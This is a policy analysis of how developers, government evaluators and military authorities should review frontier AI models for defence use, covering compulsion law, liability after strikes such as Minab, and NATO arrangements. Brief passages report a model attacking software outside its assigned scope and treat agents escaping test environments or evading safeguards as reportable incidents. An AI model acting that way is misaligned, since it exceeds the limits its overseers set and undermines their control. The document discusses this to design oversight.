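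Forced retraining would be much harder to justify, because a model with different weights looks like a new product. The Defense Production Act's definition of services does include developing critical technology, and some agencies have claimed that they can order products a company does not normally make. But the Act does not clearly give them that power, and courts have been sceptical of agencies that find vast powers in ambiguous laws. When the FBI tried to make Apple unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order the company to help, though the comparison is imperfect because the FBI relied on a weaker law. A company could also claim that its training choices are protected speech, a question courts have not settled.

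A demand to remove safeguards could fall into either category. Switching off a filter does not change the weights, and Anthropic would struggle to call the result a new product when Claude Gov already runs without a filter that blocks anything. Removing trained-in refusals requires retraining, which would make that claim easier. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could describe the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra as an item it does not supply. Anthropic would find it harder to say that of Mythos, which it already provides to selected customers.

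Either form of compulsion would be new. Dodge, an expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said nobody had used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. Other uses described in 2026 were milder. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes voluntary agreements with munitions makers, and Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) describes purchases and financial support for the petroleum industry. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) already considers the law a general-purpose tool for presidential intervention in the economy. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, the Act had been extended only through September 2026, so an official who wanted to use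 it now would first have to confirm that Congress had renewed it.

The Act would also work poorly in an emergency. A company would probably comply under protest, since refusal can be a crime, and within days ask a court to block the order. Retraining takes time and needs the cooperation of the engineers who object to it, and the Department would then have to test the result. The threat may be more useful to the government than the order. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that merely having such a power available can be enough leverage. A fallback rule should therefore require the president or secretary to try the other remedies first and explain in writing why they failed.

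### The evaluator objects or runs out of time

When a government evaluator reports a serious finding about a model, it would be better to pause the uses that the finding affects than to stop every use or merely inform the military. After British testers found that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its assigned scope, for example, a force could have suspended agents with access to live networks and kept the model for paperwork. A total stop would be more cautious, but it would take a drafting tool away from thousands of people because of a fault that matters only to cyber units. An official who wanted to lift the pause would have to answer the finding in writing, whereas the military could ignore a purely advisory finding without explanation.

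An evaluator can abuse this rule by deciding how serious a finding is after seeing who would be inconvenienced. Under pressure, the evaluator might describe an attack as "unexpected behaviour". The evaluator and the military should agree beforehand on some results that trigger a pause automatically, such as a completed attack on a system the instructions had excluded.

Missed deadlines need their own rule. The June 2026 executive order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model but does not set out what happens if it takes longer. There are several ways to treat a failure to respond in time, and each gives somebody a reason to stall until the deadline passes.

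| When the deadline passes | Whom the rule favours | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as consent | The developer and the units that want the model | The developer hands over documents late, or the government starves the evaluator of staff |
| Silence counts as refusal | Whoever wants to keep the current system | The evaluator blocks a model without having to give a reason |
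| A named official must decide | Whoever the official answers to | The official approves everything, or lets the file wait on another desk |
| The military gets a time-limited approval | Units with an urgent need | Officials keep renewing the approval and never finish the test |

No single rule suits every use. The evaluator's silence could reasonably count as consent for office work, where staff can correct mistakes, and as refusal for target proposals. For intelligence analysis, a 30-day approval with full logging would let work begin while the evaluator finishes. Under any of these rules, the deadline should start only when the evaluator has the model and the documents it needs. Otherwise a developer could use up most of the time before testing begins.

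Under the counter-drone memorandum, unanswered requests go up to the secretary's office, so silence is not treated as a decision. The weakness is that the office cannot evaluate a model itself. It can find more testers, extend the deadline once or accept the risk, and it should have to record its choice.

### The military authority declines

If the military authority declines a use, neither the developer nor the evaluator can authorise it instead. The pressure to reverse the decision comes from inside the force, where the unit that wanted the model may appeal to a more senior commander, look for a more willing approver, or ask for a waiver.

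An appeal is reasonable because the first official may be too cautious. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the counter-drone task force will not tolerate slow approvals while the danger grows quickly. A late approval can harm a base commander with drones overhead, as can a bad one. But the memorandum requires officials to sign an explanation when they refuse a request, and the published summaries mention no such requirement when they approve one. A busy official therefore has a reason to approve. For frontier models, officials should sign an explanation whether they approve or refuse.

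The memorandum also directs officials to use tests and approvals from other services and agencies. Using their test results saves time, but accepting their approvals is riskier because one lenient command could in effect approve a model for the whole force. A navy unit's tests of ship recognition are useful to an army unit, but they do not justify approving the same model for finding trucks in a city.

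Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, any of four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon for urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for realistic testing, legal review and human judgment. The directive sets no end date for a waiver, but a statute now requires the secretary to tell Congress within 30 days why the waiver was issued, which system it covers and how long it is expected to last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

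Human Rights Watch regards the waiver as a loophole. Outsiders have little evidence of how often officials have needed it. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, which could mean that none qualified or that officials had waived the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). A language model that only proposes targets to an officer is exempt from the senior review, so it would not need a waiver.

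The Department of Homeland Security has gone further, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, even a prohibition, as long as the exception is lawful and follows government-wide policy. The officer must consult colleagues and document the reasons, but one person can still suspend a ban that many people debated. Although convenient in a crisis, this power is easy to overuse at other times.

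A safer waiver would name one use and expire after a few weeks. It would leave testing and record-keeping in place, and a different official would have to sign any renewal. Congress split authority in a similar way for emergency drugs. The defense secretary identifies the emergency, and a civilian agency decides whether the product can be used.

### The model or its use changes

An approval rests on facts about a particular version, its safeguards, its tools and its purpose. When one of them changes, some of the evidence becomes outdated, but rarely all of it. Reopening every review after each update would favour keeping the old version and could leave known faults in service. If only a new contract reopened a review, the developer and the military could change the system piece by piece until the original tests no longer described it. The table proposes rules between these extremes.

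| Change | Developer review | Government evaluation | Military authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, including training for fewer refusals | Reopen in full | Repeat tests of dangerous abilities and behaviour | Repeat trials for serious uses, sample checks for office work |
| Weaker filters, same weights | Repeat safeguard tests | Repeat safeguard tests | Reopen if the approval relied on the filter |
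| New tools or data | Reopen if the developer never tested such tools | Reopen if the model can now act on other systems | Reopen, because mistakes can do different harm |
| New purpose, same model | Check known failures and the contract | Reopen if the purpose needs an untested ability | Always reopen |
| No officer approves each strike any more | Check the contract | Reopen if nobody tested the model without supervision | Always reopen, with senior review if the system is now an autonomous weapon |
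| New enemy tactics or surroundings | Share relevant failures | Usually leave closed | Repeat operational tests |
| Theft of weights or suspected tampering | Reopen the security review | Test for altered behaviour | Suspend sensitive uses until the facts are known |

Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review only if a modified weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one, which leaves a programme office room to call a large change small. A separate, stricter section requires any change made after the first operational tests to be tested enough to show that critical safety features still work, with automated tools wherever feasible. The same approach would suit language models. Running every new version through a standard set of old test cases would help show whether the change was substantial, however the supplier described it.

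A change of procedure can matter as much as a change of software. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the defence company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A force could turn the drones into autonomous weapons by dropping that step, and a rule that applied only to new software would not cover that change.

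Approvals for particular attacks can also go out of date within minutes. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. The directive does not count a general type of tank as a "specific target group", so the safer reading is that hunting them individually requires new approval.

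The developer may also change a model that is already in use. Wei and Shu would let the military stay on one version until it chooses to move, and return to an earlier one if the new version is unsatisfactory. NSPM-11 calls for contracts under which no company can "disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system, according to Mondaq. Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, describes the rule as a ban on changes without prior approval. The difference matters for OpenAI, which says it runs and updates the filters on its classified deployment itself. Read literally, the quoted wording would deny OpenAI the ability to make material changes, which would end that arrangement. The arrangement could continue if the rule only required approval, though the Department would then need a fast way to approve urgent filter repairs.

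These rules work only if somebody notices the change, and KJZZ reported that some of the Department's own project officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems. S. 5601, the bill on large AI contractors by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would put part of the burden on suppliers, who would have to report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours and recertify their information at least every 90 days. According to Vincent, they would also have to report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue was material.

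The information they supply would include evasions of safeguards and actions a model took unprompted, which a military authority needs to know about before it renews an approval. The seven-day deadline has a weakness, because it starts only when the company calls a problem material, and the company may be slow to do so. The Department could reduce this delay by listing problems that always count as material, such as an agent leaving its test environment.

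The bill was still a proposal in October 2026. Congress had not finished the 2027 defence authorisation act, which could include the bill, when Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reviewed the year's remaining business on October 29. The defence secretary would have 180 days after passage to issue the regulations, so a bill passed in December might impose no duties until June 2027. The Department could write the same deadlines into its contracts sooner. It would also have to decide which approvals each kind of report suspends, because otherwise the reports would only document problems.

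### One proposal under three rules

Suppose a force has approved a model to sort drone footage for its analysts. Ten days into a war, the commander wants the model to nominate targets, with an officer checking each one. The developer objects that the model confuses civilian and military vehicles in towns. The military authorisation needs reopening because the model's purpose has changed, even though its weights have not.

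Suppose staff nominate 20 targets a day and get 3% of them wrong. The model would replace the staff and nominate 60 a day, half in towns and half in open country. Its error rate is 9% in towns and 1% in open country, or 5% overall, but nobody knows the model's error rates yet. Officers catch half of all wrong nominations, whether they come from staff or the model.

The first rule gives the developer a veto, so the model keeps sorting footage and staff keep choosing targets. The second allows any lawful use, so the commander hears the objection and starts the next day. Under the third, the objection suspends the new use for ten days while analysis continues. During the suspension, the model nominates targets in a trial, but nobody acts on its nominations, and an evaluator compares them with the staff's choices. A named official outside the command then decides in writing. In this case, the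 trial reveals the problem in towns, and the official approves the model for 20 days in open country only, while staff concentrate on the towns.

| Over 30 days | Nominations | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones that officers miss | Missed errors per 100 nominations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer veto | 600 | 18 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Any lawful use | 1,800 | 90 | 45 | 2.5 |
| Suspend, test and decide | 1,200 | 24 | 12 | 1.0 |

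The veto produces the fewest errors but also the fewest nominations, and it prevents the model from doing the part of the job it does better than the staff. The commander's preferred rule triples nominations but multiplies missed errors by five, and some of those errors involve occupied civilian cars. The suspension gives the lowest error rate because the developer's warning leads to a test and then to a narrower use of the model.

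That result holds only if the model's errors are concentrated in places that a trial can identify. If the model were wrong 5% of the time everywhere, the same narrow approval would let through about 24 errors, or 2 per 100 nominations. That is worse than relying on staff alone, so the official should refuse. Ten days may also be too few to detect the pattern, particularly if the enemy changes its tactics afterwards, so the force should keep comparing the model's nominations with independent information while the approval lasts.

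The suspension also means that the force forgoes 400 nominations in the first ten days, compared with an immediate start. If the enemy is firing missiles at a city, the commander has a strong case for a shorter trial limited to missile launchers. The official could grant this trial within a day or two, on the condition that the approval excludes vehicles in towns, the developer's specific concern.

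Each party could still try to cheat. The developer might raise a new objection every ten days, so it should get only one suspension for each change of use unless it brings new evidence. The command might label target nomination "analysis" and never ask for approval, but the system's logs would help to expose this. If the developer's real objection is one of principle, the successful trial will not satisfy it. It could then give notice and stop supplying new versions, and the force could use the notice period to test another supplier's model on the same footage.

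## Who answers for harm: the developer and the state

A model can pass a careful trial, receive a narrow approval and still contribute to a strike on the wrong building. If people die, somebody should have to explain the deaths, pay compensation or lose their job. The state and the developer both answer for their conduct, but mostly to different people and for different failures.

| Question | The state | The developer |
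|---|---|---|
| To whom does it answer? | The injured state, courts that have jurisdiction, the legislature, voters | The Department as its customer, regulators, shareholders, and injured people if a court will hear them |
| For what? | Breaches of the law of war by its forces, and its policy in general | A broken contract, a defective product, a missing warning, misleading claims |
| By what procedure? | Military investigation, court martial, congressional hearing, international claim, election | Contract dispute, civil lawsuit, regulatory inquiry, shareholder vote |
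| With what remedy? | Compensation, apology, punishment of individuals, loss of office | Damages, termination, a changed product, fines, new directors |

These are the possibilities on paper. A civilian whom an American strike injures abroad can use very few of them.

### What the state answers for

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. A Hague convention of 1907, which the United States ratified, requires a state that violates the rules of land warfare to pay compensation where the case demands it. The state remains responsible when its forces use a commercial model. The analyst who accepts the model's answer and the commander who acts on it both belong to those forces, so the state cannot shift responsibility for their error to its supplier. Wei and Shu note that the state stays legally accountable even though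 it relies on companies for models, data and computing.

The state is responsible only if somebody broke a rule. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A force that does this and still hits a clinic may have broken no law and owe the victims nothing. If staff relied on the model when they could have obtained a new satellite image within an hour, the mistake is much harder to excuse.

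Individuals can also be criminally responsible. A commander who orders an attack answers for that order directly. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, a commander also answers for crimes committed by subordinates under the commander's effective control, if the commander knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A model is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the analyst honestly believed the model's answer, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

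The commander's knowledge of the model's faults therefore matters a great deal. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence cannot. A commander who ignores a known fault is closer to recklessness than one who did not know about it.

Even a clear breach may never reach a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. In American courts, sovereign immunity protects the government from lawsuits unless it consents to them. The Federal Tort Claims Act waives that immunity for many injuries, but not for those that arise from combatant activities in wartime or occur in a foreign country.

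Victims' families may get a settlement from the state even when their lawsuits fail. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the United States and the companies that built the ship's Aegis air defence system, but a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. Iran brought its own case at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

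In October 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban-held building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military published a redacted investigation within seven months and disciplined 16 people. It brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had knowingly attacked a hospital.

### The school in Minab

The most relevant incident of 2026 is the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on February 28, the first day of the war. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Other counts put the death toll above 170.

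Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon investigation to reporters. They said the military had listed the site years earlier as a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and never corrected the entry. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

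Staff entered the site into Palantir's Maven platform, and it became a recommended target for the first day. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to check each one. The officials said that some staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

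The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, however, blame people rather than software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date, but differ on whether the software failed to catch this or staff ignored it.

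Claude was available through Maven, but no public finding shows that it or any other frontier model helped select the school. Minab is therefore evidence about how people use AI-assisted targeting software, but it does not prove that a frontier model failed.

Another check, review by the teams that work to reduce civilian harm, had largely disappeared before the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Their review had become routine but was never mandatory, so the strike could go ahead without it. Officials could not tell whether a review would have caught the error.

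Scrutiny of the state's responsibility for the Minab school strike has so far come mainly from outside inquiries. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report is not binding, though it could support a later case. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

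Congress has had little more success getting answers. In March more than 40 senators asked Hegseth, among other things, whether staff had used AI to choose targets, and more than 150 House members wrote to him the next day. Truthout's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026), an opinion article, reported in July that neither group had received a substantive answer. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the investigation report until after the elections, although officials said it had been nearly finished for months.

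A House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Department to deliver the report within 30 days of completing it. The Department could still delay delivery by saying the investigation is unfinished, as it did in October. A better clause would set a calendar date for delivering the report.

Jeremy Scahill of Drop Site News, which investigated the strike, said on October 5 in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) that the government had not announced any compensation for the families either.

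### What the developer answers for

A developer answers first to its customer. If a model falls short of the contract, the Department can demand a repair, withhold payment or end the agreement. An injured civilian has no rights under that contract, and the model's users may not know its terms. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven, but that staff who use such tools often understand differently who checks what.

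Product liability could give the injured person a claim. In most American states, a manufacturer answers for harm caused by a defective design or an inadequate warning. The plaintiff usually has to show that a safer design was feasible, or that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The developer would also argue that the analyst's and commander's decisions, not the model's answer, caused the deaths. This argument is weaker if the developer sold the model specifically to speed up those decisions.

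Product liability and procurement law can give a developer conflicting incentives. A plaintiff might argue that a safer model would have refused to identify a building as a target from old images. But if a developer trains a model to refuse such requests, the Department may treat the refusal as a security risk, and the D.C. Circuit has upheld such a finding against Anthropic.

Regulators can act against a company that misleads people about the safety of its product, but no American regulator licenses models for military use. Shareholders can replace directors or sue over a risk the company hid, though they would recover only their own losses. Employees can refuse the work, resign or speak publicly, as hundreds at Google did before its classified agreement. These actions might make a developer more careful, but they don't compensate the families of people killed.

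### Boyle, Hencely and the general-purpose model

A military supplier can sometimes stop a lawsuit before a court decides whether its product was defective. The main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Supreme Court held that state law cannot hold a supplier liable for a design defect when the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers involved.

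A general-purpose model is a poor fit for the requirement of precise specifications, because the Department buys a version of a commercial product and no official approves its weights. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court majority repeated that the defence generally does not cover stock products or features that the specifications do not address. Its example is an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. The manufacturer can provide that capacity and still obey a state's safety rules. A contract is similar if it requires accurate intelligence summaries but does not specify how the model should treat outdated labels on a map.

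A custom military version could come closer. Suppose a contract sets a maximum refusal rate, as the Department once sought from OpenAI, and the model helps with a dangerous request that the commercial version would have refused. The developer could say that the government ordered the feature that caused the harm. The clause would not help the developer if the harm came from a misread satellite image.

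Proving that a model conformed to its specifications is also hard. A model required to be right 95% of the time can meet that standard and still be wrong about a particular building, so one error does not prove a breach. To prove that it complied, the developer needs test results for the exact version of the model. The duty to warn is easier to meet. A developer satisfies that part of the defence by telling the Department in writing where its model fails, but it loses the whole defence if it withholds a known danger.

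Contractors have also relied on the combatant-activities exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Congress wrote it to protect the government, but several appeals courts extended its logic to companies working alongside troops. The Supreme Court rejected the broadest version of that extension in *Hencely* on April 22, 2026. The case arose from a 2016 attack at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up. The Army concluded that Fluor had supervised him poorly, against the Army's instructions. The bomb disabled a soldier, Winston Hencely, who sued Fluor.

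The justices voted six to three to let his claim proceed. Even if the exception implies some protection for contractors, it can only cover conduct fairly attributable to the military. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) says the ruling replaces a blanket rule with an inquiry into specific conduct. Plaintiffs can now try to show that what the company did differed from what the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*.

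The outcome of a lawsuit over a targeting model depends largely on which conduct it challenges. A plaintiff would sue over the training, because the developer chose the training data while the military ordered the strike. The developer would reply that nobody was hurt until an officer ordered an attack, so a court could not decide the case without judging that order. The appeals court in the airliner case protected the makers of Aegis partly because the harm came from authorised military force. *Hencely* makes that protection less certain, but a court could still reach the same result where an officer chose to fire.

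How a company supplies its model may also matter. Anthropic could not see or change Claude after delivery, so the arrangement resembled a sale of equipment. OpenAI says it runs the filters on its classified deployment itself. If its staff let a filter fail in breach of the contract, the company would be in much the same position as Fluor.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, demanding sensitive documents and cross-examining commanders. This worry is at least as serious for a targeting model, because the developer would need classified logs to show what output the model gave the analyst. The government could withhold them as state secrets, and the court might then have to dismiss the case without deciding who was at fault. Congress could also bar suits against contractors over combat work, as it already has over atomic weapons testing,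 or narrow contractors' protection further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026).

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think it would be hard to assign responsibility even without immunity or secrecy. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we blame the maker or operator of a machine because they control what it does, but a machine that learns can act in ways that neither could have predicted. He concluded that it would be unfair to blame them for those acts, and that society would have to either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

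Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, its programmers did not choose the target, and its commander could not predict the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he considers using these weapons unethical. But he allows that if the makers have disclosed that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who deploy it anyway take on the responsibility.

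Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that people decide how reliable a weapon has to be, as they do for bridges and medicines. Engineers answer for harm if the weapon falls short of that standard, and officials do if they set it too low. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders can have enough control to be responsible because they decide whether to use the weapon at all. Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), would make states pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons even without proof that any person was at fault.

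These replies are fairly convincing for models that propose targets, since an analyst and a commander still make their own choices. It is less clear that anyone could prove fault. The officials who described the Minab investigation blamed many small decisions that added up, each of which may look excusable by itself. Crootof's proposal would help the victims in such a case, but only if states agreed to pay.

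Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how the human operator nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. An analyst who gets 30 seconds for each target is in that position. The people who set that pace should bear more responsibility for errors than the analyst.

### One strike with three different histories

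Suppose a model labels a building as a militia headquarters. A militia used it two years ago, but it now houses a clinic. The analyst compares the label with an old photograph, finds that they match, and accepts it. New images are available, but nobody asks for them, and the commander orders a strike that kills 19 people.

The state is responsible in every version, because its forces skipped a feasible check. If allied staff had helped to choose the target, their governments might share that responsibility. The commander answers for the order, and the analyst answers for a careless check. The developer's earlier conduct affects how serious the commander's fault was and whether the developer has to pay.

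In one version of events, the developer had warned the Department in writing that the model often repeats old labels and that nobody should use it to confirm what a building is now. If the commander read this warning, the failure to request new images looks reckless. If the warning stayed in a purchasing office, the official who kept it there bears much of the blame, though the commander could still be at fault for approving the use without asking about known failures. The developer could rebut a claim that it failed to warn, but it might still face a claim over the design, particularly if it knew the Department was ignoring the warning and kept sending updates for the same purpose.

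If the developer had instead accepted "any lawful use" and given no warning, that clause would not make an unlawful attack lawful or take away rights from people who never signed it. It would also not be a specification under *Boyle*, because it describes what the customer may do, not how the developer must build the model. A developer that knew about the old labels could therefore face a claim for failing to warn, unless a court decided that the lawsuit was really about the strike. The commander could truthfully say that nobody had mentioned the problem with the labels.

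In the remaining history, nobody told the developer about the targeting, and it believed that analysts used the model to summarise reports. A manufacturer can be liable for uses it should have foreseen, and after the press coverage of Maven, a company that sells to the Department would struggle to argue that targeting was unforeseeable. The developer's position is much better if the contract excluded targeting. The Department's position is worse, because it hid the purpose from the people most likely to know about the fault and so lost the chance to be warned. The developer knew how the model failed, but no document connected that failure to the military's use of the model.

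### Keeping evidence of who knew

The order of the reviews affects whether the developer's list of failures is on file by the day of the strike. If the developer goes first, the list is in the file when the military official approves the use. The official signs to confirm having read it, so an investigator can later establish what the official knew. If the military goes first, the developer's warning may arrive after the strike, too late to be evidence of the commander's state of mind. Simultaneous reviews can create the same problem unless approval waits for all of them.

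A record can exist and still fail to reach the right person, as happened with the analyst's note about Minab. A warning about the model therefore has to appear in the software that the targeting staff use. It also has to be specific enough to give a commander something to check, such as "The model often repeats labels that are more than a year old." A developer worried about lawsuits could warn against every military use, but a commander would learn nothing from that.

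Investigators also need to reconstruct the model's answer, and the logs that Wei and Shu propose would help. The state should keep a working copy of any model version that contributed to a strike. Without it, nobody can test whether the model made the error rarely or routinely.

Commanders and developers both have reasons to avoid creating this evidence. A written warning helps the developer in court and harms a commander who ignored it, so a commander may prefer not to receive one. A developer may avoid testing for a fault that it would then have to disclose. Requiring a signed list of known failures before any approval for targeting would make it harder for either to defend their ignorance. A list that omitted an obvious test would be evidence of carelessness.

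### Accountability to voters

Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues for letting the state decide, largely because voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

The midterm elections of November 2026 give this argument some support. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Vice President JD Vance wrote that "the reason we lost is the war", as CBS News' *Trump asking advisers if Hegseth should stay after midterm losses, sources say* reports. The Korea Times' *Trump says Hegseth doing 'a very good job'* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised to investigate how Hegseth has run the Pentagon. From January they will have the majorities to do so.

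But voters went to the polls without the military's own account of its deadliest mistake of the war. If the reporting on the delay is right, Hegseth's advisers planned this. The families in Minab could not vote. An election also covers everything a government has done. WOKV's *The Latest* reports that some Republicans blamed their losses on the war and the resulting rise in petrol prices, which is little evidence of what voters thought of AI in targeting. Trump kept Hegseth in office, and later in November the House blocked a resolution to impeach him.

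None of this makes a company a better judge of military policy. A developer's directors answer to fewer people than the government does, and Iranian families cannot vote out either one. Accountability to voters is a good reason to give a public official the final decision, as long as that official cannot also control when the public learns the results.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because the model was not reliable enough. Holding officials accountable after the event does not make the model more reliable or help the people it misidentified. The prospect of losing office does make some officials more careful beforehand, as supporters of state control can argue, but only if those officials know about the fault and expect the public to find out. Voters can reasonably decide how much risk their forces should accept, but their government can tell them what that risk is only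 if somebody has measured the model's error rate before the forces use it.

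## When the user is an alliance

NATO has 32 member states, and each government answers to its own voters and courts for what its forces do. When they share an AI system, the developer and the evaluator may each need to review the model only once. Military authorisation is more complicated because a NATO headquarters can run the system, but each government still decides what its own forces may do with the results.

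### What NATO decides and what its members keep

NATO decides by consensus, so any member can block a common policy. Under NATO doctrine, members that lend troops and aircraft to a NATO commander for an operation keep full command of them, including the right to take them back. Even the mutual defence clause, Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, leaves each member to take "such action as it deems necessary".

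| Matter | What NATO decides | What each member keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Systems for NATO's own headquarters | Systems for national forces |
| Principles and standards | A common baseline | Stricter national rules, and whether to use NATO's tools |
| Security approval | Access to NATO networks | Access to national networks |
| Legal review | Legal advice to NATO commanders | Review of new weapons and methods |
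| Use of force | The plan and the targets proposed to members | Limits on its forces, and refusal of a mission |
| Exports | Nothing | Whether its companies may supply a technology, and whether a buyer may pass it on |

Members also have different legal duties. Article 36, the treaty duty to review new weapons, binds 30 of the 32 members, because the United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol that contains it. NATO itself is not a party. If it buys software that proposes targets, the duty to review the software's use as a method of warfare falls on the members whose forces act on the proposals, and their lawyers may reach different conclusions.

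The need for export permission can delay an ally even after a sale. In January 2023 Poland needed Germany's consent to send German-made Leopard 2 tanks from its own army to Ukraine. American rules on military technology often require similar consent, and a government could attach the same condition to a model's weights.

### Principles and a review board

In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, members agreed on six principles for AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle is the most relevant to the order of reviews. It calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within them throughout a system's life, through "NATO and/or national certification procedures". The "and/or" lets members share the work, but it also lets each assume that another has done it. The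 principles are a baseline and don't override national or international obligations.

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI and frontier models. It aimed to create an alliance-wide system for testing AI, based on test centres affiliated with its innovation accelerator, DIANA. It also acknowledged that it needed to better understand which testers and AI safety bodies were available. A few months later, NATO began buying a platform to run such models.

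The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, on which each member has one nominee, is responsible for turning the principles into practice. According to NATO (2022), the leaders of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles. Members may choose whether to use the board's tools, so its review is advisory for them. The board must also not create "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

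The board could have more influence over NATO's own staff, who must comply with its certification standard once it exists. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the completion date, but NATO does not appear to have published a finished version. NATO planned a process standard, which would check whether a team had followed the right steps. A team can follow every step and still field a model that often mistakes farm vehicles for missile launchers, so a commander would also need test results.

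### The purchase of Maven

NATO's largest known AI purchase is a version of Maven, the Palantir platform that American forces use for targeting. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's networks, completed the deal on March 25, 2025, six months after outlining the requirement. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting, intelligence and planning among the system's purposes and mentions large language models. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that members agreed to buy the system without a competition and that nine of them already used Maven.

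The platform reached full operational capability on June 22, 2026. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately approved it for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, said the approval allowed its use "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities". The approval permits those uses on the network, but a security board cannot decide whether a Dutch pilot may attack a building that the software has suggested as a target.

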